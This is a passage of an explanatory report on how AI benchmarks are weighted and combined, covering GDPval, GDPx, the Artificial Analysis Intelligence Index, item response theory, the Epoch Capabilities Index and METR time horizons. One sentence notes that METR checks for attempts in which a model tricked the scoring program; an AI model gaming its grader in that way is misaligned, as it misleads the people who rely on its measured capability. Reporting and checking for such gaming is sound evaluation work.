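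| Weighting | Weight of each kind of work | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | The same for all | How well does the model do across the categories on the list? |
| Employment | Number of workers | How well does it do the work of a randomly chosen worker? |
| Wage bill | Workers × average pay | How well does it do the work behind an average dollar of wages? |
| Share of GDP | Value that the sector adds | How well does it do work in the sectors that produce the most? |
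| Working time | Hours that people spend on the task | How well does it do the work of a randomly chosen hour? |
| Expected AI revenue | Forecast spending on AI for this work | How well does it do the work that customers will pay AI to do? |

Equal weights depend on how the evaluator divides work into categories. If an evaluator splits "computing" into "programming" and "data analysis", computing work counts twice as much relative to other work. Employment and wage-bill weights don't have this problem, because splitting a category also splits its workers and their pay.

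Employment and wage-bill weights differ most where pay is very high or very low. Childcare, for example, gets much more weight by number of workers than by total wages. GDP shares track labour less closely than either, because GDP includes profits and rents as well as wages. Real estate has a large share of US GDP partly because the national accounts include the rent that homeowners would pay for their own homes, which an AI system could not produce however good it was at office work.

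Time weights are most useful within an occupation, where they stop a rare task from counting as much as one that fills half the week. An evaluator can combine them with the wage bill by multiplying the number of workers by their average pay and by the share of their time the task takes. If 100,000 clerks earn $60,000 each and spend 5% of their time checking invoices, the weight of invoice checking is $300 million.

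It is hard to find out how people spend their time. O*NET asks workers how often they do a task, but a nurse may glance at a chart 20 times a day and spend longer on one conversation with a family. Mercor's time shares come from a language model rather than timesheets. Wang and colleagues used O*NET's ratings of how important each activity is to an occupation, and they caution that their results don't show how many workers perform each activity.

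#### A worked example

Suppose two models have the following scores on tests of three kinds of work. The scores are invented, but the wage bills are real US figures from *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*.

| | Model A | Model B | US wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 80 | 50 | $564 billion |
| Office support | 50 | 55 | $870 billion |
| Management | 40 | 60 | $1,326 billion |
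| **Mean with equal weights** | **56.7** | **55.0** | |
| **Mean weighted by wage bill** | **51.3** | **56.4** | |

With equal weights, model A comes out ahead. Weighting by wage bill puts B ahead, because management accounts for 48% of the total and computing for only 20%. Model A's weighted score is

*(564 × 80 + 870 × 50 + 1,326 × 40) ÷ (564 + 870 + 1,326) = 51.3.*

A leads by 30 points in computing, while B leads by 5 in office support and 20 in management. A therefore has the higher average only if 30 times computing's weight is more than 5 times office support's weight plus 20 times management's weight. An evaluator can use this calculation to find how far the weights would have to move to change the ranking. When the result is close with equal weights, as it is here, a small change in the weights can reverse it.

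Which ranking to use depends on its purpose. A software company should probably choose A regardless of the national wage bill, while a forecaster studying the whole labour market has more reason to consider B's lead. The example assumes that a score of 50 means the same thing on all three tests, which is rarely true of separate benchmarks.

An evaluator who takes a plain average of all the test items is also using weights, because each kind of work counts according to how many items it has. If the items were distributed as in the mapping study, with 8,622 for computing and about 270 for management, and office support were left out, the average would be almost entirely a computing score. Model A would score 78.8 and model B 50.3. Weighting the same two kinds of work by wage bill would give 51.9 for A and 57.0 for B.

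#### Untested work and changing weights

Weights can't make up for missing tests. Suppose a model scores 60% on tests that represent 10% of working hours. An evaluator who averages only over the tested work and reports 60% is assuming that the model would do equally well on everything else. Without that assumption, the model's score for all working hours could be anywhere from 6%, if it failed at all the untested work, to 96%, if it succeeded at all of it. Mercor's estimate of coverage suggests that an economy-wide score today would have about this much uncertainty, even if every test were perfect.

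Updating the weights every year can also change a model's score when the model itself has not changed. If AI reduced employment in the work it does best, the wage bill for that work would shrink, and so would its weight. In the example, halving the wage bill for computing would lower model A's score from 51.3 to 48.1. To measure a trend, an evaluator can fix the weights at their values in a base year, as statisticians do with some price indexes. When the weights become too outdated, the evaluator can calculate one year's score with both the old and new weights to show how much of the change comes from the weights.

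### GDPval, GDPx and the choice of domains

In November 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released the benchmark GDPx as an alternative to GDPval. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue against building a general benchmark around shares of GDP or O*NET's list of occupations. They expect most of the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors where the strongest models earn back their high cost, and think a benchmark for tracking those models should focus on the same sectors.

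GDPx covers 11 domains: chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, hardware design, materials science, software engineering, alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and recursive self-improvement (using AI to improve AI). It deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. SemiAnalysis created the 206 tasks with 14 specialised data companies.

Even the best models fail at most of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 led the launch leaderboard on SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* site with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported 19.3% for the new GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2.

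OpenAI used GDP and wages only to choose which occupations GDPval includes. The public tasks come to five per occupation, so in a plain average an occupation with a small wage bill counts as much as one with a large one. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which work to include, and much less about how to weight it.

#### The case for GDPx

SemiAnalysis is right that GDP is a poor guide to where better AI models will make a difference. It measures what people and capital produce now, including rents and other income that doesn't come from tasks AI could do. Kan and colleagues add that many tasks already aren't worth the price of a top model. If a cheap model can write a routine letter well enough, testing the most expensive models on such letters reveals little about progress at the frontier.

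But the list of domains rests on a forecast, and not all of them clearly fit it. Chip design and software engineering are obvious candidates for high spending on AI. Alignment and recursive self-improvement matter a great deal to AI companies, but they are research areas more than sectors with customers. Their inclusion suggests that SemiAnalysis also chose domains for their importance to AI development, which is a reasonable criterion but a different one from revenue.

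A revenue forecast can also be wrong in a way the benchmark would never show. If insurers unexpectedly became some of the biggest buyers of AI, GDPx would not measure the improvement that made this possible. Revenue also depends on prices, regulation and competition, so even an accurate forecast would produce weights that partly reflect factors other than capability.

The low top score comes from the difficulty of the tasks, so it doesn't show that SemiAnalysis chose the right domains either. Someone could write equally hard tasks for insurance or government work, and an economy-wide benchmark made of them would leave just as much room for improvement. Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval for dating from September 2025, before agents were in wide use, but this is likewise an objection to the design of its tasks, not its choice of occupations.

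#### What the GDPx scores measure

Difficulty also affects how much each domain counts in practice. Almost every model scored 0 in finance and law at launch, so those domains did little to distinguish the models. If the 11 domains count equally, a model that scores 12% overall with zeros in finance and law averages nearly 15% in the other nine. In the November update, Kan and colleagues also published a ranking with partial credit, which helps distinguish models in finance and law.

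That second ranking leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where safety filters block some models from attempting tasks. Kan and colleagues think either ranking could be called correct. Someone choosing a model for biology work needs the score with the filters on, because they can't use a blocked ability. Someone tracking AI capability also wants to know about abilities the public can't use. The second ranking only partly helps them, because it drops the three domains instead of testing the models in them without filters.

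With 206 tasks, small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another. If each task is one equally weighted trial, a score of 12% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Comparing models on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but the order of the top three at launch could still have been due to chance. The rise from 12.0% to 19.3% within a month is better evidence of a real difference.

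The choice of domains did not change which model came first at launch. Claude Opus 5.5 led GDPx, and it also leads the GDPval-AA ratings, whose choice of occupations SemiAnalysis considers a mistake. Muse Wonder Full is practically level with Claude Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA but scored 9.0% on GDPx, a quarter less than Claude's score. This one comparison can't isolate the effect of the domains, because the two benchmarks also differ in difficulty and grading.

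#### The case for broad sampling

A broad sample of occupations can reveal AI capability spreading to work that nobody considered a promising market. It also gives less weight to the interests of AI companies and their investors. Patwardhan and colleagues report that GDPval covers most of O*NET's work activities for its 44 occupations, which is a reasonable basis for claims about those occupations.

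GDPval covers only occupations that are mainly digital and in the largest sectors, and Wang and colleagues could map it to fewer than half of the job families. An average over its tasks leaves out most physical work and many smaller office occupations, including some that AI might do well, so it can't support claims about the whole economy.

GDPx is probably the better of the two for comparing today's strongest models, because its tasks are much harder. It is a poor measure of how much of the economy's work AI can do, because it deliberately leaves out most of that work. Selecting tests by GDP or O*NET is therefore a mistake only for some purposes. Both kinds of benchmark are more useful when their builders publish scores by domain, as SemiAnalysis does, because readers can then weight the included domains themselves.

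### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Some composite indexes mix occupational tasks with academic questions. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is one of the simplest, because the company chooses fixed weights and publishes them in its methodology. Version 5.0.1 gives each of four categories a quarter of the weight.

| Category | Test | What models do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
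| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Tasks from business projects lasting several weeks | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific tasks on a command line | 15% |
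| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions: accuracy (10%) and not making up answers (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | 10% |

These weights don't follow employment, wages or working hours. Coding counts as much as all the other knowledge work combined, and science's share of the index is far larger than its share of the labour market. The index therefore measures general ability, using some occupational tasks, and a rise of 5 points doesn't mean AI can do 5% more of people's work.

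Most of the tests produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which the company has to convert. It uses

*score = (Elo − 500) ÷ 2000,*

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. A rating of 1500 becomes 50%. An extra 100 rating points add 5 percentage points to the AA-Briefcase score and, at a weight of 15%, 0.75 points to the index.

The range in this formula works like an additional weight. If the company divided by 1500 instead of 2000, the same 100 points would add 1 point to the index, although AA-Briefcase's official weight would still be 15%. The company says it may adjust the range as models improve. It fixes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so that later comparisons don't change old scores.

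#### How an average hides a weak score

Suppose one model scores 65 in all four categories, while another scores 85 in knowledge work, 85 in coding, 70 in science and 20 in general knowledge. Both have an index score of 65. The second model would be a bad choice for anyone who needs reliable facts, but readers can't tell this from its overall score.

A weakness is even easier to miss when the test that measures it has a small weight. Avoiding made-up answers accounts for 5% of the index, so a model whose score on it fell from 90% to 10% would lose only 4 points overall. A rise of 27 percentage points in the model's FrontierCode score would offset that loss, even though the loss could matter far more to a law firm than the gain.

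This also happens with real models. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest overall score on GDPx in late November, but Kan and colleagues describe it as bad at software engineering. A company that used the overall ranking to pick a coding model could have ended up with a poor one.

Some tests prevent this kind of compensation within a single task. AutomationBench-AA gives a task zero points if the model breaks one of the task's rules, however many objectives it completes. An evaluator can also penalise uneven results across an index by using a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. In the example above, the even model would keep its 65, while the uneven one would fall to about 56. But a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. When GDPx launched, nearly every model scored 0 in finance and law, so this method would have given nearly every model an overall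 score of zero.

A test's influence on the ranking also depends on how much models' scores on it differ. Terminal-Bench 4.0 makes up 10% of the Intelligence Index, but Kan and colleagues already consider it saturated. If they are right, it adds about the same amount to every leading model's score and has little effect on how those models rank. A test with a lower weight but more widely spread scores could affect the order more, which is one reason some evaluators estimate weights from the results instead of fixing them in advance.

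#### New versions and other weights

Artificial Analysis often replaces the tests in its index. In June 2026, version 4.1 gave GDPval-AA v2 a weight of 20%, more than any other test, and also included GPQA and a banking test (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By September, Artificial Analysis had moved to version 4.2 and was reporting results on GDP.pdf (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5.0.1 includes GDP.pdf but leaves out GDPval-AA, GPQA and the banking test.

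Such changes can favour one model over another. GPT-6 Astra had a lower GDPval-AA rating than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 33.2% on GDP.pdf against 28.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an index used only one of these tests for professional work, the choice of test would determine which model looked better. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. He records the date and version of the scores he uses and splits the index into its four categories, which shows uneven results.

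Replacing old tests keeps the index useful for comparing current models, but scores from before and after the change can't be compared directly. To measure progress across versions, an evaluator would need to run some of the same models on both the old and new tests, or compare results on the individual benchmarks that stayed the same.

Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for single fields such as law, healthcare and finance, each with its own weights, as described in its *Capability Indexes Methodology*. According to the Japanese version, *能力指数の方法論*, the weights reflect how often each capability comes up in the field's work, based on a classification of activities like O*NET's. The finance and accounting index gives 30% to business knowledge and 30% to multi-step knowledge work, which it measures with GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase. GDPval-AA still counts towards a model's finance score,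 although it no longer affects the model's position in the general index.

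## Putting different benchmarks on one scale

A weighted average of test scores only works well if every model has taken every test. When results are missing, averages favour the models that took easier tests. For example, a weak model that averages 85% on two easy exams would rank far above a stronger one that averages 40% on two hard exams.

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) measured this problem in simulations, where the correct order of the test-takers is known. As the data became sparser and the tests differed more in difficulty, the rank correlation between simple averages and the correct order fell from 1.000, a perfect match, to 0.242. With item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing, the correlation never fell below 0.993. Real benchmark results are messier than simulated ones, so 0.993 is probably close to the best case.

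### Item response theory

Examiners often need to compare students who sat different exams. IRT lets them do this by estimating the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. A student's estimated ability rises when they get hard questions right, and a question's estimated difficulty rises when able students get it wrong. Because each estimate depends on the other, a computer can search for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers at once.

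A common version of IRT uses this formula:

*chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))*

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The question's discrimination is how sharply that chance rises with ability around that point. When discrimination is high, a small increase in ability takes a student from nearly always getting the question wrong to nearly always getting it right. An ambiguous question has low discrimination, because good students get it wrong almost as often as weak ones.

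Evaluators can apply IRT to AI models in the same way if they have each model's answer to each question. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) did this with 192 models and 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's result, which cut the cost of testing by 97–99%.

Answers to individual questions can also help separate models near the top of a test. On one safety benchmark in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Item response theory (IRT) can separate models with similar scores because it uses which questions each one failed. The exact order of the best models is still uncertain because it depends on few failures.

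### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Many benchmarks publish only overall scores. Ho and colleagues therefore applied the same kind of curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, which let them combine far more tests. Their method became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded their paper, but Epoch AI owns the index and publishes the code.

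The ECI's formula is

*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))*

A model's capability is its ECI. A benchmark's difficulty is the ECI at which the expected score is 50%, so models and benchmarks share one scale. A benchmark's slope is how quickly the expected score rises with ECI around that point. If all the questions are about equally hard, a model that can answer one can probably answer most of the others, so the slope is steep. A mix of easy and hard questions gives a shallower slope.

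Before fitting the curve, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing earns 0, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains in an appendix on the index. On an exam with four options per question, a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%. If a model has several results on the same benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI uses the best one.

#### Two benchmarks with the same difficulty

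Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

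A model at ECI 150 has a capability 4.6 points above WeirdML's difficulty. Multiplying this difference by the slope gives 0.37, and 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.37)) is 59%.

ARC-AGI separates models better than WeirdML does when their capability is close to ARC-AGI's difficulty. Between ECI 140 and 150, the expected score rises by 47 points on ARC-AGI and by 20 on WeirdML. If both tests are equally noisy, a small difference in capability is much easier to detect on ARC-AGI.

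But ARC-AGI also saturates sooner than WeirdML. By the same formula, a model with an ECI of 165 should score about 98% on ARC-AGI, and a model with an ECI of 175 about 99.8%. On WeirdML, the expected scores are 83% and 91%, still a measurable difference. This matters for today's best models, since Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI of 174 in November 2026.

#### Is the scale really even?

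Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends partly on the shape of the curve fitted to the benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it did about as well as the S-shaped curve in cross-validation on data held back from the fit.

On the straight line, improving from 90% to 99% takes the same gain in capability as improving from 50% to 59%, but on the S-shaped curve it takes 6.6 times as much. The choice of shape matters less for a model that also has middling scores on harder tests, because those scores determine most of its ECI.

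### How overlapping tests link benchmarks

The ECI can compare two models that have no test in common, as long as other models connect them. For example, a set of results that Epoch AI published for an earlier version of the index includes three mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems), and FrontierMath (very hard problems). No model had scores on all three. Llama 2-70B had only a GSM8K score, 70%. GPT-5 had no GSM8K score, but it scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath. GPT-4o mini connects the two models because it had scores on both GSM8K (91%) and OTIS Mock AIME (7%).

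The calculation is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1. Rearranging the ECI formula gives

*capability − difficulty = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ slope*

1. Model P takes only the easy test and scores 73%, so its capability is 10 points above the easy test's difficulty.
2. Model Q takes both tests. It scores 88% on the easy one, which puts it 20 points above that test's difficulty, and 27% on the hard one, which puts it 10 points below. The hard test is therefore 30 points harder than the easy test.
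3. Model R takes only the hard test and scores 50%, so its capability equals the hard test's difficulty. It is 30 points above the easy test's difficulty and 20 points above model P.

In practice, the slopes are unknown too, so the method needs several models that have scores on both tests. It also uses all the links in the data at once. For example, two mathematics benchmarks may be linked through models that have scores on the same science exam.

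A link between two tests is weak if the models that took both have extreme scores on one of them. In Epoch AI's three-benchmark data, the five models with results on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME scored between 82% and 92% on the first and between 1% and 7% on the second. At a slope of 0.1, the difference between scoring 1% and 3% corresponds to 11 points of capability, so one or two lucky answers could shift the estimated gap between the tests a lot. The index includes other benchmarks that help link the two.

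### The Bayesian version

No model's scores fit the curve exactly. In the 2025 paper, the fitted curves explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. An index therefore needs a way to measure how uncertain each capability estimate is.

In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method for calculating the ECI. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, say that it gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. The original method searched for the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fitted best, while the new one produces thousands of plausible sets. A model's published ECI is the mean of its plausible values, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the method's assumptions are right, there is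 a 90% chance that the interval contains the model's capability.

The plausible sets are especially useful when two models are close. Before the change, Epoch AI gave o3 an ECI of 147.1 (interval 145.3 to 148.5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro an ECI of 144.6 (interval 142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, but a reader can't work out from them how likely it is that o3 is better. With the Bayesian method, an evaluator can count the plausible sets in which one model is ahead. If it leads in 3,600 of 4,000, the chance that it is better is 90%.

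Epoch AI fits the ECI using only benchmark scores. It does not assume that newer models, or models trained with more computing power, are more capable, so the method does not build in a rise in ECI scores over time.

#### Noise

The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, meaning how far scores typically fall from the curve. The noise is greatest at an expected score of 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. If *σ* is the standard deviation at 50%, then at an expected score of *μ* it is

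*2σ√(μ(1 − μ))*

If a benchmark's standard deviation is 10 percentage points at a score of 50%, it is 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. Scoring a given amount above expectation raises a model's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) less on a noisy benchmark than on a reliable one.

#### The two anchor models

The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would change no expected score, and neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore has to choose the scale. In every plausible set, it fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

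*ECI = 130 + 20 × (model − Claude 3.5 Sonnet) ÷ (GPT-5 − Claude 3.5 Sonnet)*

The terms in brackets are capabilities on the original, unscaled measure. Suppose one plausible set of these capabilities has Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1, GPT-5 at 3 and a new model at 5. The new model's ECI is 170. If another set differs only in having GPT-5 at 2.8, the new model's ECI is about 174. The anchors have no credible intervals because their ECI values never change. Uncertainty about the gap between them becomes part of the other models' intervals instead, and it matters most for models far from both anchors.

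#### Four informative scores

To get an ECI, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after the correction for guessing. As recently as June 2026, Epoch AI's *FAQ* listed a minimum of four benchmark evaluations, whatever the scores. Under the new rule, a model with ten results would not qualify if seven were above 90%. As benchmarks saturate, Epoch AI will need to keep adding harder ones so that the best models still qualify.

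The index also includes the extreme scores of models that qualify. The statistical distribution that Epoch AI uses for the noise can't produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces these scores with 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) criticised the effect of this choice on the index in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The choice could matter because the formula converts small differences near 100% into large differences in capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the difficulty and 99% to 22 points above, though a model at either level could get a perfect score on a test of 50 questions.

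The table compares the current index with the original paper. Epoch AI adopted the two anchor models before it switched to the Bayesian method.

| | 2025 paper | Present ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting method | Least squares: the single best fit | Bayesian: many plausible fits |
| Noise | Every score counts equally | A separate estimate for each benchmark |
| Uncertainty | How far a capability can move before the fit gets 5% worse | 90% credible interval |
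| Fixed points | The benchmark WinoGrande has difficulty 0 and slope 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150 |
| Models included | At least four scores | At least four scores between 10% and 90% |

### Adding occupational task tests

The ECI can include any test that produces a score between 0 and 1. Many occupational task tests do, though the formula fits some of them better than others.

Rubric scores are the simplest case. An evaluator can use either APEX-Agents measure, Pass@1 or the mean score, which gives partial credit, but not mix them. Gemini 3 Flash got 24.0% on Pass@1 and a mean score of 39.5%. On a curve with a slope of 0.1, that gap would look like 7 points of capability. The two measures need separate difficulties, as if they came from different benchmarks.

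GDPval's win-or-tie rate also fits the ECI, because every model is compared with the same human work. But the ECI's curve rises to 100%, and a model whose work was much better than the professionals' might never score close to that, because expert graders often disagree. An evaluator could give the curve a lower ceiling, but would have to estimate it while few models are near it.

The Remote Labor Index's automation rate is a suitable kind of score, but most results are still very low. Claude Fable 5's 15.8% would count towards the four informative scores that a model needs, but the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would not.

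The ECI began with very little occupational content. Its 2025 list of benchmarks included The Agent Company, which tests AI agents on the work of employees at a simulated software company. SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real problems from software projects, is arguably another occupational test. The list did not include GDPval, the Remote Labor Index or APEX-Agents. By June 2026, the index had 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, which favours adding more tests of paid work.

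#### Elo ratings

GDPval-AA can't enter the ECI in its usual form, because it produces Elo ratings. The formula behind these ratings is

*chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))*

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of comparisons with it, and one rated 400 points above should win 91%. The win rate follows the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, but with a rival model in place of the benchmark. Rival models keep changing, whereas a benchmark's questions can stay the same for years. If every model in the pool improved equally, their win rates against each other would not change, so their relative ratings would show no progress.

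Epoch AI leaves out tests scored with Elo ratings, such as WebDev Arena, because the ECI needs scores between 0 and 1. An evaluator could convert Elo ratings to this scale by choosing one opponent and calculating each model's chance of beating it. On the Remote Labor Index, for example, Manus's rating of 509, compared with 1,000 for the freelancers, implies that graders would prefer its work to theirs about 6% of the time. This method works only if the opponent's work and the grading stay the same.

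Other statistical models can use Elo-type ratings as they are. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) combined results from Artificial Analysis in a model that treats each result as a linear function of capability plus noise. It transforms only the percentage scores, stretching the differences near 0% and 100%. To account for tests that change over time, the paper counts a test as new if more than half of the AI models' scores on it change between two dates and the median change is at least one percentage point. Within each version of Artificial Analysis' own index, the paper's ranking of AI models agreed closely with the index's, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.99.

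A looser method is to treat gaps on two scales as equivalent if they are equally common. *Frontier Lag*, which studies how academic papers represent AI capability, equated a gap of 12 ECI points with one of 94.7 points on the Arena leaderboard because both were at the same percentile in its sample. This method can help check whether a finding depends on the choice of scale, but it can't link individual tests.

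### Weaknesses and Epoch AI's replies

#### Selective reporting

AI companies choose which of their results to publish. IRT can still estimate a model's ability well if the developer skipped a hard test, because it accounts for the difficulty of the tests that the model did take. But if the developer ran the test and hid a disappointing score, the published scores make the model look better than it is, and no one can tell from the data that a score was hidden.

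Epoch AI acknowledges that relying only on developers' reports could bias the index. It also runs some of the benchmarks itself (five in 2025) and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not the model does well. These sources reduce the bias, but a new model may at first have few results other than its developer's.

Using the best score on each benchmark introduces a smaller bias. If two models are equally good, the one evaluators have tried in six settings will tend to have a higher best score than the one they have tried in only one. Ho and colleagues note that outside sources generally don't use the same scaffold for every model, and they list better infrastructure for like-for-like testing among the work still to do.

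#### Training for the test

Developers can also train a model to do well on particular benchmarks without making it much better at anything else. Epoch AI acknowledges that this leads the ECI to overestimate some models. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the real gap between open and closed models is larger than their ECI scores indicate.

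Ho and colleagues tried to measure the effect with benchmarks from 2024 and later. They split these into 9 for which a leading AI company had published a result and 10 for which none had, then estimated the models' capabilities separately from each group. The estimates from the first group were higher by 0.12 units on the paper's scale, or roughly 3 ECI points. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of this size (*p*-values from 0.1 to 0.37), so the result could be due to chance.

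This test is too weak to rule out the concern. A company can publish a result on a benchmark it didn't train for, or train for one and publish nothing. An average over many models could also hide heavy training for the benchmark by a few developers.

#### Too little overlap

The ECI's comparisons across several years depend on benchmarks that have results for both old and new models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar method to build a price index for AI services. It treats a benchmark as a link only if there are at least ten results from each side of 1 July 2024 and scores still vary among the later models, with a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points. The linking benchmarks ranked models similarly but not identically, with a median correlation of 0.81 between pairs of benchmarks.

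Sparse data affect some models much more than others. Among the 782 models in *The Price of Intelligence*, the largest standard error was about 25 times the median. When Ho and colleagues lowered the minimum number of results a model needed, more models had surprisingly high or low estimated capabilities. To address this problem, Epoch AI requires each model to have at least four informative scores, and it has added older benchmarks to widen the range of difficulty.

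The positions of new benchmarks are uncertain too, because when no model does well on a test yet, nearly all its scores are on the flat, lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the hardest benchmarks were probably too high for this reason.

Weak links between benchmarks can also make two versions of the same index hard to compare. Anthropic adapted the ECI's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. According to a page of third-party notes titled *Epoch AI*, few results connect these with the public data, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

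#### Specialised models

Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model, scored 76% on GSM8K, against 70% for Llama 2-70B, but in Epoch AI's earlier data its ECI was 109, against 117 for Llama. Its other results may have been poor because it was a specialist, or its training may have made it unusually good at GSM8K problems. The ECI alone can't distinguish between the two, because it describes each model with one number.

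#### The choice of benchmarks

Unlike the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the ECI has no published list of weights. Epoch AI says it gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks and infers their difficulty from the data instead of setting it by hand. Adding several benchmarks of one kind still pulls the index towards that kind of ability.

Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, as Ho and colleagues note, just as splitting a category does in an equally weighted average. Applying IRT to individual questions would avoid this problem, but not the larger one of deciding how many questions to include about mathematics, programming or accounting.

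The choice of benchmarks can change which model comes first. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how the group recalculates capabilities from the benchmarks in one field, using the earlier least-squares method. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a general ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, according to Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a page of work by the researcher who leads the index. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Claude led by 167 to 164. An index with more programming tests could have reversed the overall order.

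Some fields barely affect the general index. It contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, for example, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to calculate a separate score for that field. Ho and colleagues suggest that users choose their own set of benchmarks or give more weight to the ones they consider relevant. Someone interested in office work could do this with occupational task tests, if enough models have scores on both those tests and the other benchmarks in the index.

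## Using human working time as the scale

An ECI of 150 means that a model is about as capable as GPT-5, but the number has no meaning outside the index. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in human working time instead. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that METR predicts the model will complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. GPT-4's 50% horizon is about 4 minutes.

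METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR argued that AI agents often fail more because they struggle to string many actions together than because they lack the skill for any single step. Longer tasks should therefore be harder for them, and METR found that the time a task takes humans strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

### How METR computes a time horizon

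METR's current method dates from January 2026 and was built on 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people whose times set the scale are contractors with an average of about five years' experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can.

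About four people typically attempt each task. METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. This method can't be used when nobody attempts a task or too few people succeed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at UC Berkeley, reports that 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

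Each model then attempts every task about six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's staff check for attempts in which the model tricked the scoring program. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√*n*. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, rather than 16 times.

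Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. METR (2026) gives the formula in a note on its modelling assumptions, and it is equivalent to

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^slope)*

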